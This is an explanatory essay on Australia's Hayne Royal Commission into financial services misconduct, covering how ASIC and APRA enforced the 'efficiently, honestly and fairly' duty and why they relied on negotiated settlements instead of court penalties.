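# Australia's Hayne Royal Commission and the enforcement of broad conduct duties

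## Australia's financial regulators and the Hayne Commission

The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry (the Commission) was an Australian public inquiry that ran from December 2017 to February 2019. Most Australians know it as the Hayne Royal Commission, after Kenneth Hayne, the retired High Court judge who conducted it alone. Lawyers also call it the Financial Services Royal Commission. Superannuation is Australia's system of compulsory retirement saving, in which employers pay into pension funds for their staff. The government asked Hayne to examine the conduct of banks, insurers, pension funds, financial advisers and loan brokers, and how well their regulators dealt with misconduct when they found it. Much of his answer on the regulators concerned their use of the courts.

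### Twin peaks and the licence

Two national agencies share most of the regulation of Australian finance. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and the conduct of financial firms, including how they sell, what they tell customers and whether they do the work they charge for. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, meaning their ability to keep their financial promises. This arrangement, which Australians call "twin peaks", came out of the Wallis Inquiry, a government review of the financial system in 1996 and 1997. Hayne's *Final Report* (2019) for the Financial Services Royal Commission recounts that one reason for the split was the Wallis Inquiry's view that an agency with both jobs tends to put soundness ahead of consumer protection.

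A prudential supervisor wants to learn of trouble early and fix it quietly, since a public dispute with a bank might alarm its depositors. Wayne Byres, then APRA's chair, told Hayne that if APRA were taking a lot of enforcement action, he would probably have to conclude that it was a poor supervisor, because ideally it should prevent such problems. A conduct regulator has less reason to be discreet, because part of its purpose is to deter other firms, which can only learn from cases they hear about.

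Superannuation fits the division badly. A bank owes its depositor a definite sum, but the trustee of a pension fund usually promises only to manage the member's account in the member's best interests. A trustee can therefore harm members while the fund stays solvent. At the time of the Commission, the superannuation statute mostly limited ASIC to policing disclosure and left most of the trustees' other duties to APRA, which did not approach them with consumer protection in mind. Hayne thought regulators were therefore unlikely to act when a member was harmed, and he recommended that ASIC gain the power to enforce those duties too.

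Hayne did not want to change the division of responsibilities between regulators any further. ASIC's remit was already very large. It administered 11 statutes, and the main one, the Corporations Act, had grown in length by 178% since 1981. Hayne considered moving some of ASIC's consumer work to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which does similar work in the rest of the economy, but decided that the disruption would outweigh the benefits. He also accepted the Treasury's point that transferring duties between agencies leaves the total amount of work about the same.

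A firm needs permission from ASIC, APRA or both before it can do business that they regulate. Under the Corporations Act, ASIC grants the Australian financial services licence, which authorises a business to provide financial services. A firm that lends to consumers needs a separate credit licence. APRA authorises banks and general insurers, registers life insurers and licenses pension fund trustees. Financial services licence holders have continuing obligations under section 912A of the Corporations Act, including the broad duty to provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly. ASIC can pursue a breach even if no customer has sued.

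### The Commission's mandate and course

An Australian government sets up a royal commission by Letters Patent, a formal instrument in the name of the Crown, when it wants an independent inquiry into a matter of public importance. The commissioner can demand documents and compel witnesses, including bank chief executives, to answer questions in public. Because a royal commission is not a court, Hayne could not convict anyone, impose a penalty or order compensation. His recommendations did not bind Parliament or the regulators.

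The Financial Services Royal Commission's *Letters Patent* reflect that limit. They directed Hayne to inquire whether conduct "might have amounted to misconduct" and, if so, whether he should refer the question of legal proceedings to the responsible agency. According to a University of Queensland commentary, he referred 24 institutions and individuals. The wide definition of misconduct covered criminal offences, misleading conduct, breaches of trust or duty, unconscionable conduct, and any breach of a professional standard or a widely adopted benchmark. Hayne could also examine practices that fell below "community standards and expectations". His terms of reference included the adequacy of existing law and the ability of the regulators to identify and address misconduct. He was not required to examine policy on risks to the financial system as a whole.

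The Governor-General appointed Hayne on 14 December 2017. The hearings ran in seven rounds from March to November 2018, according to *Royal Commission*, the Australian Banking Association's page on the inquiry. Hayne delivered an interim report on 28 September 2018, and the government tabled and published it that afternoon. Its findings came only from the first four rounds, which covered consumer credit, financial services, lending to small and medium-sized businesses, and regional and remote communities (Monash Lens, 2018). The fifth and sixth rounds covered superannuation and insurance. In the seventh, Hayne put the policy questions from his interim report to bank chairs and chief executives and to the heads of ASIC and APRA. He delivered the final report on 1 February 2019, and the government published it on 4 February. It contains 76 recommendations on subjects ranging from mortgage brokers'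 pay to telephone sales of insurance, and 14 of them concern the regulators.

The Commission heard that firms had charged customers, including some who had died, for financial advice that nobody gave, and had sold people insurance they could not claim on. Insurance Journal's *Australia’s Financial Institutions Put Profit over Customers, Mis-Sold Insurance* (2018) reported other allegations, including that a legally blind pensioner was persuaded to guarantee a loan without being warned of the risks, and that a boy with Down syndrome was aggressively sold a complicated insurance product over the phone.

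Hayne attributed almost all of the misconduct to the pursuit of money. Firms had measured and rewarded sales and profit without asking whether staff had made the sales lawfully, and customers had too little knowledge and bargaining power to protect themselves. He placed the primary responsibility on the firms, their boards and their senior managers, and wrote that nothing he said about the regulators should diminish that responsibility.

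These findings may not generalise as far as the public reaction suggested. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 complaints through the Commission's website, far more than any inquiry could hear, so Hayne's staff chose case studies that seemed reasonably illustrative of them. This was a sensible way to find out what kinds of misconduct existed and how firms and regulators responded, but it cannot show how common each kind was.

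### The tools of enforcement

ASIC and APRA can respond to a suspected breach in several ways, which differ in severity and in whether a court finds that the firm broke the law.

The regulators' mildest tool is persuasion. Officials write to the firm, meet its managers and press them to change a practice or repay customers. APRA, which calls this "supervisory suasion", does much of its work this way. Persuasion is cheap and quick, and it may be enough for a firm that wants to comply. However, it leaves little public record, and an unwilling firm can prolong the process.

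An infringement notice is a more formal step, in which the regulator alleges a breach and names a sum for the firm to pay. If the firm pays, the regulator can take no further legal action over that breach. If the firm refuses, the regulator has to decide whether to sue. Legislators first devised such notices for minor offences, to keep small cases out of court, much as parking fines do. ASIC's powers began to widen in 2004, when Parliament allowed it to issue notices to listed companies for failing to keep the market informed. By the time of the Commission, the notices also covered certain consumer protection rules, where it can be genuinely arguable whether a firm has broken the rule.

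An enforceable undertaking is a set of written promises by a firm that the regulator can ask a court to enforce if the firm breaks them. ASIC describes it as an administrative settlement that it may accept instead of going to court. Its policy was to consider one only after it had begun looking into the conduct and had reason to believe that a breach had occurred. The promises can be demanding. In April 2018, the Commonwealth Bank gave APRA an undertaking to carry out a long programme of repairs to its risk management, with an independent reviewer reporting to APRA every three months until the bank had finished. But a firm has to agree to an undertaking, so the terms depend on what the firm will accept. Undertakings and paid infringement notices are both negotiated outcomes, meaning that the regulator and the firm settle the matter themselves and no court rules on the breach.

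A civil penalty case puts the breach before a judge. The regulator sues, and if it proves its case, the court can formally declare that the firm broke the law and order it to pay a penalty to the state. Such cases were rare in national law until the 1990s. Parliament legislated in 1992 to introduce civil penalties for company directors' breaches of duty, and extended them to misconduct in financial markets a decade later. Civil penalty cases combine features of civil and criminal law. The court follows civil procedure, but an individual defendant keeps the privilege against self-incrimination, and the judge should not find a breach proved on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences", a phrase Hayne quoted from an old High Court decision.

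A court can order a civil penalty only for breach of a provision that Parliament has marked as carrying one. Hayne counted 72 such provisions in the Corporations Act in November 2018, up from 50 in 2015. Other duties still bind the firm, but breaching them carries no civil penalty.

Criminal prosecution is more serious still. The prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and an individual may go to prison. ASIC investigates, but in serious cases the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, a specialist agency, decides whether to lay charges and runs the trial.

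The last sanction is loss of the licence, which ends the firm's right to do the business. ASIC can act against the licences it grants. APRA can suspend, revoke or cancel the permissions it administers, depending on the statute, and can seek the removal of individuals from their posts. Losing a licence is a real danger for a small advice firm. It is harder to imagine for a bank with millions of customers, because closure would hurt them as well as the shareholders. A board may not be very frightened by a threat that nobody expects the regulator to carry out.

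### The enforcement pyramid

This ordering of tools follows a theory that Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew the regulator's sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of licence at the tip, and the width of each layer showed how often the regulator would use it. The regulator normally starts with persuasion and stops there if the firm puts things right. If the firm stalls or offends again, the regulator moves up a layer, and it can move back down once the firm co-operates. Most cases should settle near the base, with little burden on anyone, because firms know that heavier sanctions can follow. The scheme therefore depends on the regulator using those sanctions when it has to, since persuasion stops working if firms come to believe that the regulator will never go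 further.

Australian regulators adopted the idea of escalating the severity of enforcement early. Civil penalties were added to company law partly to provide an option between persuasion and prosecution, and ASIC's written enforcement policy at the time of the Commission followed the same model. Hayne did not object to the written policy, which he called "not unorthodox". It would have allowed ASIC to take much stronger steps than it took.

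Hayne's use of the pyramid shifts its emphasis. Ayres and Braithwaite made the firm's response the main reason to escalate, so a regulator might begin with a conversation even when a breach was fairly serious. Hayne took the pyramid to rest on two practical observations, that some breaches matter more than others and that regulators have limited time and money. From these he concluded that a serious breach by a large firm calls for the highest level of response. Co-operation therefore does much less to keep a bank near the base of the pyramid under Hayne's approach than under Ayres and Braithwaite's. This matters in finance because large firms are practised at co-operating with their regulators.

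### The finding on enforcement

Hayne published his central finding about the regulators in his September 2018 interim report. He wrote that ASIC "rarely went to court" to seek public denunciation and punishment of misconduct, and that APRA "never went to court" (quoted in SBS News, *Key points in banking RC interim report*).

In December 2018, between the commission's interim and final reports, APRA began proceedings against people and companies associated with IOOF, a wealth management and superannuation group. Hayne wrote in the final report that APRA had "seldom, if ever" brought a case of that kind before. He also made clear that he had not examined all of APRA's work. He had focused mainly on superannuation and a new accountability regime for senior bankers.

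In February 2019, Hayne used the finding as the basis for Recommendation 6.2, that ASIC should start by asking whether a court should determine the consequences of a breach. He addressed it only to ASIC; APRA was still reviewing how it enforced the law.

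## The duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and its missing penalty

Section 912A of the Corporations Act lists the general obligations of every firm that holds a financial services licence. The broadest, section 912A(1)(a), is known as the general duty. It requires a licensee to "do all things necessary to ensure" that the services its licence covers "are provided efficiently, honestly and fairly", as quoted in Mallesons' *How the general efficiently honestly and fairly obligation has adapted*. No court could order a penalty for breaching this duty until 13 March 2019. The lack of a penalty complicates the usual account of the Hayne Commission, in which ASIC had a strong law and failed to use it.

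### What the duty requires

The licence holder, usually a company, owes the duty, not the individual adviser or call-centre worker, although their conduct may show that the company breached it. Credit licence holders owe a duty in the same words under section 47 of the National Consumer Credit Protection Act, so a bank that both sells investments and lends to households owes the duty under two statutes.

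The words "all things necessary to ensure" focus the duty on what the firm did beforehand. ASIC has to point to something the firm needed to do and didn't, such as training its staff or checking that a fee matched a service. If the section simply told firms to treat customers fairly, a firm might break it whenever one employee treated one customer badly.

In May 2023 intruders downloaded about 385 gigabytes of data, including clients' personal details, from the bond dealer FIIG Securities. In the Federal Court case that followed, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, Derrington (2026) accepted that the duty is forward-looking and "does not impose a standard of perfection". The judge added that a successful attack does not by itself prove a breach, since no firm could stop every attack. FIIG breached the duty because its defences were weak for more than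 four years, even though no client had lost anything for most of that time. It had kept passwords for powerful accounts in files on its own network, had left known security holes unpatched and had nobody checking its threat alerts daily.

The general duty is an evaluative provision, which means that breach depends on a judgment about whether a firm's conduct was good enough, rather than on a simple fact such as a missed filing date. Hayne thought the duty still had content. He conceded in the final report that borderline cases would arise, but compared them to an argument over which side of a few fence posts the wire should run, from which nobody learns much about the size of the field. Judges have since had to work out what the three adverbs mean and whether they form one standard or several.

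### The rules around it

Other paragraphs of section 912A cover particular parts of the business. They require licensees to have adequate financial, technological and human resources, adequate risk management systems, and competent, trained representatives. "Adequate" also calls for judgment, but these paragraphs at least identify which parts of the business a firm must check. They overlap heavily with the general duty. FIIG admitted that its weak defences broke both the general duty and the resources duty. It also broke the risk management duty, because it failed to carry out some of the controls in its own written security policies.

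The bans on misleading and unconscionable conduct are mainly in a different statute, the ASIC Act, and apply whether or not a firm holds a licence. They concern what a firm did to somebody, such as making a false statement or exploiting a customer's weakness, whereas the general duty also covers how the firm organised itself. The difference matters when, for example, a firm charges fees for advice that nobody gave. To prove a false representation, ASIC has to show that the firm made a false statement to the customer, and to prove the crime of dishonest conduct, it has to show dishonesty. Under the general duty, it can point to the firm's lack of any system for checking that advisers had done the work.

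| Rule | What ASIC has to show | Sanction before 13 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty, s 912A(1)(a) | The firm left undone something necessary for efficient, honest and fair service | No penalty |
| Adequate resources and risk management, s 912A(1)(d) and (h) | The firm's resources or risk systems fell short of its needs | No penalty |
| Misleading or deceptive conduct, ASIC Act s 12DA | Conduct likely to mislead | No civil penalty; injunctions and compensation |
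| False or misleading representations, ASIC Act s 12DB | A false or misleading statement of a listed kind | Civil penalty or prosecution |
| Unconscionable conduct, ASIC Act ss 12CA–12CC | Conduct seriously against good conscience | Civil penalty |
| Dishonest conduct, Corporations Act s 1041G | Dishonesty in relation to a financial product or service | Prosecution |

Hayne argued that the law could be reduced to six norms: obey the law, do not mislead or deceive, act fairly, provide services fit for purpose, use reasonable care and skill, and serve the best interests of anyone you act for. Existing statutes reflected these norms piecemeal. Some rules protected only consumers, and the two main Acts defined "financial product" differently. Hayne thought that the general duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly", "understood properly", covered all six norms.

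### What ASIC could do without a penalty

Before March 2019, section 912A was not a civil penalty provision. In February 2019 the Financial Services Royal Commission described the general obligations as licence conditions, which ASIC could enforce "only indirectly, by threatening withdrawal of the licence".

ASIC could realistically carry out that threat against a small advice business. The threat was hardly credible against a major bank, because carrying it out would also harm the bank's customers and might frighten other depositors and the markets. Hayne called the banking system "a central artery in the body of the economy" and gave the danger of prolonged uncertainty as a reason for finishing his inquiry on time. Few people who worried about a few more months of hearings would have wanted ASIC to shut a major bank out of its business over badly run fee systems. ASIC could instead attach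 conditions to a licence, which would govern the firm's future conduct without punishing it for past conduct.

ASIC could also ban individuals from the industry. A ban suits a dishonest adviser, but it does much less about a company whose systems charged thousands of people for services they never received, because it may be hard to find one person who decided to charge them.

ASIC could ask a court to declare that a firm had broken the law. Hayne's phrase "only indirectly" leaves out this option, which ASIC did use. For the meaning of "efficiently", Derrington relied partly on a 2012 ruling in ASIC's case against Camelot Derivatives, a firm by then in liquidation. He also cited a 2019 ruling against Westpac Securities Administration. Such rulings are valuable because they clarify the meaning of the words for every other licensee. But ASIC had to bear the cost and risk of a trial to get one,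 and a bank that lost would face bad publicity and a legal bill, but no penalty.

ASIC's remaining option was to negotiate. ASIC commissioner Hughes (2019), in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*, said that many of the agency's recent enforceable undertakings and repayment programmes had concerned breaches of section 912A. Where ASIC could rely only on this duty, losing in court was little worse for a bank than signing an undertaking, and an undertaking could at least get customers their money back.

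### The Taskforce and the 2019 Act

ASIC had complained for years about the penalties available to it. Many later reform proposals go back to its March 2014 paper, *Penalties for corporate wrongdoing*, according to ifa's *Government looks to beef up misconduct penalties* (2017). In October 2016 Kelly O'Dwyer, the minister responsible for financial services, announced the ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce. Treasury chaired it, and Treasury's *ASIC Enforcement Review* lists senior officials from ASIC, the Attorney-General's Department and the federal prosecutor's office among its members. ASIC therefore helped recommend its own new powers, although it did not control the panel.

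The ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce (2017) sent its report to O'Dwyer on 18 December 2017, four days after the Governor-General appointed Hayne. It recommended higher penalties for corporate misconduct generally, and stronger licensing and banning powers. The Commission had not yet heard a witness, so these proposals cannot have come from its hearings, though the hearings may later have affected the politics of passing them.

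In October 2017 the Taskforce suggested raising the maximum penalty for a company from $1 million to $2.625 million (all sums are in Australian dollars), three times the gain from the breach, or 10% of annual turnover (Jassmyn, 2017, *ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce suggests penalty increases*). By April 2018 the first of those figures had risen to $10.5 million, according to Conventus Law (2018). That month the government agreed, at least in principle, with all 50 of the Taskforce's recommendations. But it postponed a proposal on when firms must report their own breaches, because Hayne was going to examine how firms detect misconduct (Australian Government, 2018).

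Parliament made the change through the Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Corporate and Financial Sector Penalties) Act 2019. The Act kept the wording of the general duty and added subsection 912A(5A), which is a civil penalty provision. A licensee that breaches the general duty, the resources duty or the risk management duty now also contravenes that subsection. The Act attached civil penalties to other rules that had lacked them, including the duty to report breaches and the insurer's duty of utmost good faith. It widened the use of infringement notices, allowed courts to strip wrongdoers of their profits, and raised the maximum prison term for the most serious offences to 15 years.

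The new penalties apply only to contraventions from 13 March 2019, less than six weeks after Hayne delivered his final report. The conduct he had examined was older, so ASIC still had to prove a breach of some other provision to get a penalty for it.

### How large the penalty can be

Section 1317G(4) of the Corporations Act sets the maximum for a company at the greatest of three amounts, for each contravention:

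- 50,000 penalty units;
- three times the benefit that the company gained and the loss that it avoided, if the court can work this out;
- 10% of the company's annual turnover, up to a ceiling of 2.5 million penalty units.

A penalty unit is a dollar amount that Parliament sets for all federal law, so that it can raise many maximum penalties at once. The unit was $210 in March 2019, which made the first amount $10.5 million and the ceiling $525 million. It was $275 by the first half of 2023, and Parliament raised it to $330 in November 2024, which took the first amount to $16.5 million and the ceiling to $825 million. Federal law provides for an inflation adjustment in July 2026, so the current figures should be somewhat higher.

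Suppose that a company with an annual turnover of $4 billion gained $30 million from one contravention when the penalty unit was $330. The first amount is $16.5 million, the second is $90 million and the third is $400 million, so the court could order a penalty of up to $400 million. The turnover limb usually sets the maximum for large firms, and it applies even where nobody can calculate what the company gained. At that unit value, a company reaches the ceiling when its turnover reaches $8.25 billion.

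Actual penalties can be far below the maximum. FIIG admitted three contraventions, one for each duty it had broken. Using the first amount at the 2023 unit value, the parties calculated a limit of $13.75 million for each, or $41.25 million in total. Derrington ordered $2.5 million, about 6% of that. The contraventions overlapped, nobody suggested that FIIG had acted deliberately, and it had co-operated from an early stage. The court's declarations cover FIIG's conduct from 13 March 2019, the first day on which such conduct could be penalised. If the failures had ended the day before, ASIC could have obtained declarations but no penalty under section 912A.

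### Did ASIC fail to litigate the duty?

Hayne's September 2018 interim report made separate points about the general duty and about enforcement, and later summaries tend to run them together.

Hayne used the duty mainly to argue against new legislation, and The Conversation's *Banking Royal Commission's damning report* quotes him on this point. The law already required licensees to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, and most of the conduct he condemned was already unlawful, so he reasoned that another statute repeating the duty would add little but complexity. His finding concerned what firms owed their customers. He could not have found that ASIC had chosen not to seek penalties for breaches of the general duty, because the duty carried no penalty.

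Hayne also criticised ASIC's enforcement more broadly. "Civil penalty proceedings have seldom been brought," he wrote, as quoted in Mortgage Business' *RC report slams ASIC response to misconduct*. This criticism must concern other provisions that did carry penalties. So must his remark that firms paid far less under enforceable undertakings than the penalties ASIC could have asked a court to impose.

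Hughes gave ASIC's side in his speech, calling the section 912A obligations the "cornerstone" of what licensees owe their customers. He said that many of the Commission's referrals to ASIC, and many of its case studies, concerned breaches of them. ASIC was then pursuing 13 referred matters and 30 of the case studies. The Commission's final report confirms the legal point. But Hughes was defending his agency, and he did not say how many of the referrals and case studies concerned such breaches, or in how many of those the same facts would have supported a case under a provision that did carry a penalty.

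Conduct that breached the duty might often have breached other provisions that did carry a penalty. Hayne's final report considered whether charging fees for no service could be dishonest conduct under section 1041G. A bank that keeps billing a customer for advice it does not provide may also be falsely representing that it is entitled to the money. Infringement notices are even clearer evidence that ASIC chose not to litigate. ASIC could issue them only for provisions that already carried a penalty, so whenever it accepted payment on one, it gave up a case it could have taken to court.

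Still, these provisions were imperfect substitutes. Unconscionable conduct in particular is hard to prove. In 2019 ASIC lost a High Court case, by four judges to three, against a man named Kobelt who supplied credit to mostly Aboriginal customers in remote South Australia. Some failures, such as poor supervision or slow repayment, may involve no false statement or dishonesty, and the general duty fitted those best. The old $1 million maximum under the Corporations Act also makes it harder to separate the limits of the statute from ASIC's own choices. A regulator with a limited budget might reasonably hesitate to spend years in court seeking a penalty that would be trivial for a major bank.

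ASIC brought no penalty cases under the general duty before March 2019 because the statute set no penalty for breaching it. ASIC could, however, have chosen to seek more declarations against large firms. Its choices explain much more about its enforcement in general. ASIC denied that it had started from the question of how to settle, but after the interim report it accepted that it should take large institutions to court more often. Calculating what percentage was due to statute and what percentage to choice would require reviewing each settled matter to see what else the evidence could have proved.

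Hayne wrote in the final report that some firms were still unwilling to act on the duty until ASIC had agreed with them about what it required. Because courts had rarely ruled on the duty and breaching it carried no penalty, a bank could treat the meaning of "fairly" as something to negotiate with the regulator.

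## How the regulators settled instead of suing

In the years before the Commission, ASIC usually dealt with misconduct at a large financial firm by reaching an agreement with the firm. "ASIC has almost always sought to negotiate what will be done in response," Hayne wrote in the interim report, as quoted in Mortgage Business. APRA also avoided the courts, though for different reasons, and its dealings with firms were even less public.

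### The steps of a settlement

Licence holders had to tell ASIC about significant breaches of the law, so a matter often began with the firm's own account of what it had done, or might have done, wrong. Many of these accounts came late. In his final report, Hayne described "prolonged and repeated failures" by large firms to report breaches, and blamed an unwillingness to accept responsibility for misconduct.

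Hayne thought the same unwillingness explained why the next stage took so long. The firm and ASIC negotiated over how to compensate customers and what to change in the firm's systems, which led to a remediation programme, a plan to find and repay the affected customers. They also had to agree on how to close the matter. In a passage of the interim report that The Conversation reproduces, Hayne wrote that little usually happened beyond an apology, a slow remediation programme and "protracted negotiation" over a media release, an infringement notice or an enforceable undertaking.

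Firms could negotiate even the publicity about a settlement. In September 2018 the Commission heard that ASIC had let the Commonwealth Bank draft a media release about the bank's own misleading marketing, according to Accountants Daily's *ASIC cops it as royal commission report released*. A firm cannot edit a judge's published findings, but if the case settles, the media release may be all that customers and competitors ever read about it.

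ASIC collected less than $1.3 million from the four major banks through infringement notices in ten years, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. That is an average of less than $33,000 a year for each bank. Customers got back far more through remediation. Hayne expected National Australia Bank (NAB) and one of its superannuation trustees to repay more than $100 million over a single kind of misconduct.

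Repayment is not a penalty. Hayne considered it an important aim, but complained that ASIC did not seem to recognise that a firm might spend much less on remedying a breach than it had gained from it. Suppose a bank wrongly takes $10 million from each of two groups of customers, and ASIC learns about only one. If the bank repays that group and pays no penalty, it keeps the $10 million it took from the other.

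ASIC was more willing to use its stronger powers against individuals. Hayne acknowledged that it banned people from the industry, and The New Daily (2018) quotes him as noting that the criminal prosecutions "have all been directed at individuals". Accountants Daily had long raised the concern that ASIC concentrated on the smaller end of the market because a suburban firm is much easier to catch than a major bank. Its readers often work in small practices and so had an interest in making this complaint, but it fits Hayne's account.

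### What a paid notice settles

Hayne's main example of a weak infringement notice concerned the insurer AAI. ASIC alleged that AAI had made misleading statements about one of its policies, and issued four notices. AAI told ASIC throughout the investigation that it did not believe its advertising was misleading, but it paid the full $43,200. Gary Dransfield, who gave evidence for the company, said AAI had thought it appropriate to meet its regulator's requirements.

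The policies had brought in $426 million in premiums in the relevant year, so AAI paid about 0.01% of that. Its profit would have been much smaller than its premiums, because insurers pay claims out of premiums, but even if the profit was only 5% of premiums, the notices would have cost AAI about 0.2% of it. Counsel asked Dransfield whether the damage to AAI's reputation had made it want to contest the allegations. He answered that the general view was "we should pay the penalty [and] move on".

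A firm that pays an infringement notice admits nothing, and the law does not treat it as having committed the breach. Since payment also barred ASIC from suing, no court decided whether AAI had misled its customers. AAI either closed a case of misleading advertising for a trivial sum or paid the notices over lawful advertising. Other insurers learned nothing from the notices about what they could say in their own advertisements.

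The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, had already called the use of notices for substantive breaches "lazy regulation" because it gives the community no guidance on what conduct is wrong. The ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce rejected this criticism in 2017 and recommended extending notices to more provisions. Hayne sided with the critics, though he accepted that a notice works well when a firm has failed to file a return on time, since there is little to dispute. He also noted that ASIC could report a notice as an "enforcement action". An agency that counts its enforcement actions can therefore appear busy even if the penalties have little effect on firms.

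### Undertakings that admitted only "concerns"

Enforceable undertakings could impose much heavier burdens than infringement notices, but they often also left open whether the firm had broken the law. ASIC considered an undertaking only when it already had reason to suspect a breach, yet the firm often acknowledged only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns" about its conduct.

A firm that acknowledges ASIC's concern in an undertaking has not admitted a breach, because ASIC can reasonably be concerned about a firm that turns out to have complied with the law. Hayne added that undertakings often recorded too little factual detail to prove a breach. If the firm later broke its promises, a court would consider the undertaking, not the original conduct. A customer who wanted to sue over that conduct would still have to prove the case from the beginning.

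Firms had good reasons to insist on such wording, and ASIC had reasons to accept it. Hayne assumed that what a firm would agree to depended on the strength of the evidence, the other remedies open to ASIC and the firm's willingness to acknowledge ASIC's concerns. Where ASIC could rely only on the general duty, which carried no penalty, its other remedies were poor. If it had demanded an admission, it might have lost the undertaking, and with it a repayment programme or an independent review.

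ASIC's published test also made undertakings easy to justify. ASIC would generally accept an undertaking only if it offered the most effective regulatory outcome. ASIC counted an outcome as effective if it did "all or any" of four things: promote confidence in the markets, deter the firm, deter other firms, and improve the firm's compliance programme. An undertaking could therefore pass by improving the compliance programme, even if it deterred no one.

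Hayne thought that a firm that had admitted nothing might regard its promises as a cost of doing business, or of "placating the regulator". He also observed that without a court's decision, ASIC, the firm and the rest of the market could not be sure the conduct had been wrong.

### Fees for no service

The longest of these negotiations concerned "fees for no service", the practice of charging customers for financial advice they did not receive. Many customers had agreed to pay a continuing fee for regular advice, and firms kept collecting it when no adviser gave the advice. Hayne set out the chronology in his final report as proof that misconduct needs public denunciation and punishment.

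In April 2015 ASIC announced that it was investigating "multiple instances" of the practice, and in October 2016 it published a report on the problem. Another year and a half passed before ASIC accepted undertakings from ANZ, one of the four major banks, and from two of the Commonwealth Bank's advice businesses. It announced them on 6 and 13 April 2018, just before the Commission first took evidence on the subject. Hayne later cited both as examples of undertakings that did little more than promise not to offend again, "with or without an immaterial 'public benefit payment'".

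The Commission returned to the subject in August 2018, when it examined fees taken from superannuation accounts. In September, ASIC began civil penalty proceedings against MLC Nominees and NULIS Nominees, two trustee companies connected with NAB, over certain advice fees. This was the first civil penalty case in Hayne's chronology, and it came nearly three and a half years after ASIC announced its investigation.

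Michael West Media, a website strongly critical of the banks, argued that the April undertakings appeared to have undermined the Commission by limiting what it could recommend against ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank. Hayne recorded the undertakings' timing but did not allege that they were meant to limit the Commission. They did not stop him from considering whether charging fees for no service could be a crime.

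Evidence to the Commission indicated that some firms may have kept charging these fees until the Commission examined them in public, even though ASIC had by then been investigating for about three years and had published its report. Hayne also heard that firms had argued with ASIC at length over how to design their repayment programmes. He took this as a sign that they did not accept that they had done wrong, and he thought a court ruling would have made that attitude much harder to maintain. Even in November 2018, NAB's chief executive, Andrew Thorburn, treated the whole matter as carelessness and faulty systems.

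This is strong evidence that negotiation failed, but weaker evidence of what a court case would have achieved, because Hayne said only that some firms "may" have continued, and because public hearings, not a judgment, seem to have made them stop. If ASIC had started a penalty case in 2015, it might still have been running in 2018. But the case would have made the allegations public years earlier, and the firms would have known that a judge might punish them for continuing.

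### APRA's private supervision

APRA's defence was different: it did not see policing misconduct as its main job. Its chair, Wayne Byres, told Hayne that "everything that we have says we are a prudential regulator", although he accepted that some of its powers extended to conduct. In its reply to the interim report, APRA (2018) said it had treated poor conduct as an indicator of risk, and as a prudential risk in itself only if a firm or the financial system was likely to suffer. It relied mainly on ASIC to see that firms compensated consumers.

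That division of labour was reasonable for banks, where ASIC had broad powers over conduct. ASIC's powers in superannuation were much narrower, so it could not easily take on matters that APRA did not pursue.

APRA preferred to intervene privately and before harm occurred. It could examine a firm more closely, demand particular changes or require a bank to hold more capital, which costs the bank money. APRA argued that these measures could punish a firm and deter it from repeating its conduct. It conceded that they would do little to deter other firms, which would not hear about them.

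In a September 2018 submission on superannuation, APRA listed what this approach had achieved. It had told AMP, a large wealth manager, that one of its cash investment options was producing negative returns. AMP then reviewed the fees and compensated members. APRA had also identified 28 funds that were not consistently delivering good results. Of these, 13 had left the industry or merged, four had changed their operations, and APRA had reclassified two after receiving more information. It was still working on the other nine.

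APRA chose these examples to defend its record, but they show results that litigation would have been poorly suited to achieve. A fund can perform badly without breaking the law, so supervisors who press it to merge with a better one may help its members more than a lawyer who has to prove a breach.

The approach looks weaker where trustees had broken clear rules. Banking Day's *APRA hedges on Hayne critique* cites the example of Colonial, a superannuation provider. APRA took no legal action against it, although an unacceptable practice had lasted two years. APRA replied that it required trustees to restore affected members to the position they would have been in without the error. As with ASIC's remediation programmes, members might recover their losses, but the trustee paid no penalty.

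Private supervision also depended on what APRA could find out. It had roughly 200 front-line supervisors for about 600 institutions, and it relied partly on assurances from firms and their auditors. After the hearings, it acknowledged that some firms had adopted sound policies but not applied them, and that some breaches of other regulators' rules had gone unreported.

### Why APRA did not sue the trustees

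The Commission questioned Helen Rowell, APRA's deputy chair, about this record on 17 August 2018. Asked whether APRA would ever take a trustee to court, she called this a "potential" step but said others, such as an enforceable undertaking, would be preferable (Mitchell, 2018, *Time, money and ASIC ‘impeded’ APRA*). She also said an undertaking could remove someone from the industry faster and more efficiently than a court case (Investment Magazine, 2018, *Urgent need for tougher trustee penalties*).

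Yet APRA had hardly used the alternative Rowell preferred. Mitchell reports in *APRA tells Hayne the 'threat' of litigation is sufficient* that Rowell admitted no corporate trustee had been required to give an undertaking over superannuation in the previous ten years. She rejected the suggestion that APRA worked "behind closed doors".

APRA had taken some formal action against individuals. After the collapse of Trio Capital, a superannuation trustee, it replaced Trio as trustee and began court proceedings between 2011 and 2013 to disqualify one of Trio's directors. It eventually accepted undertakings from 13 former directors, which kept them out of responsible positions in superannuation for various periods. Hayne's statement in the interim report that APRA "never went to court" was therefore too absolute. But the Trio case followed a collapse, which prudential regulators exist to prevent,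 so it does not show that APRA was willing to sue a solvent trustee for treating its members badly.

APRA had a partial legal excuse for not suing. Section 52 of the superannuation statute required trustees to promise to act in members' best interests, but breaking this promise, like breaching the general duty that ASIC enforced, carried no civil penalty. APRA could direct a trustee to comply and could sue only if the trustee disobeyed. It could also add conditions to the trustee's licence, cancel the licence, or ask a court to disqualify the individuals responsible. APRA argued that these steps might be disproportionate when a breach was minor or had already ended.

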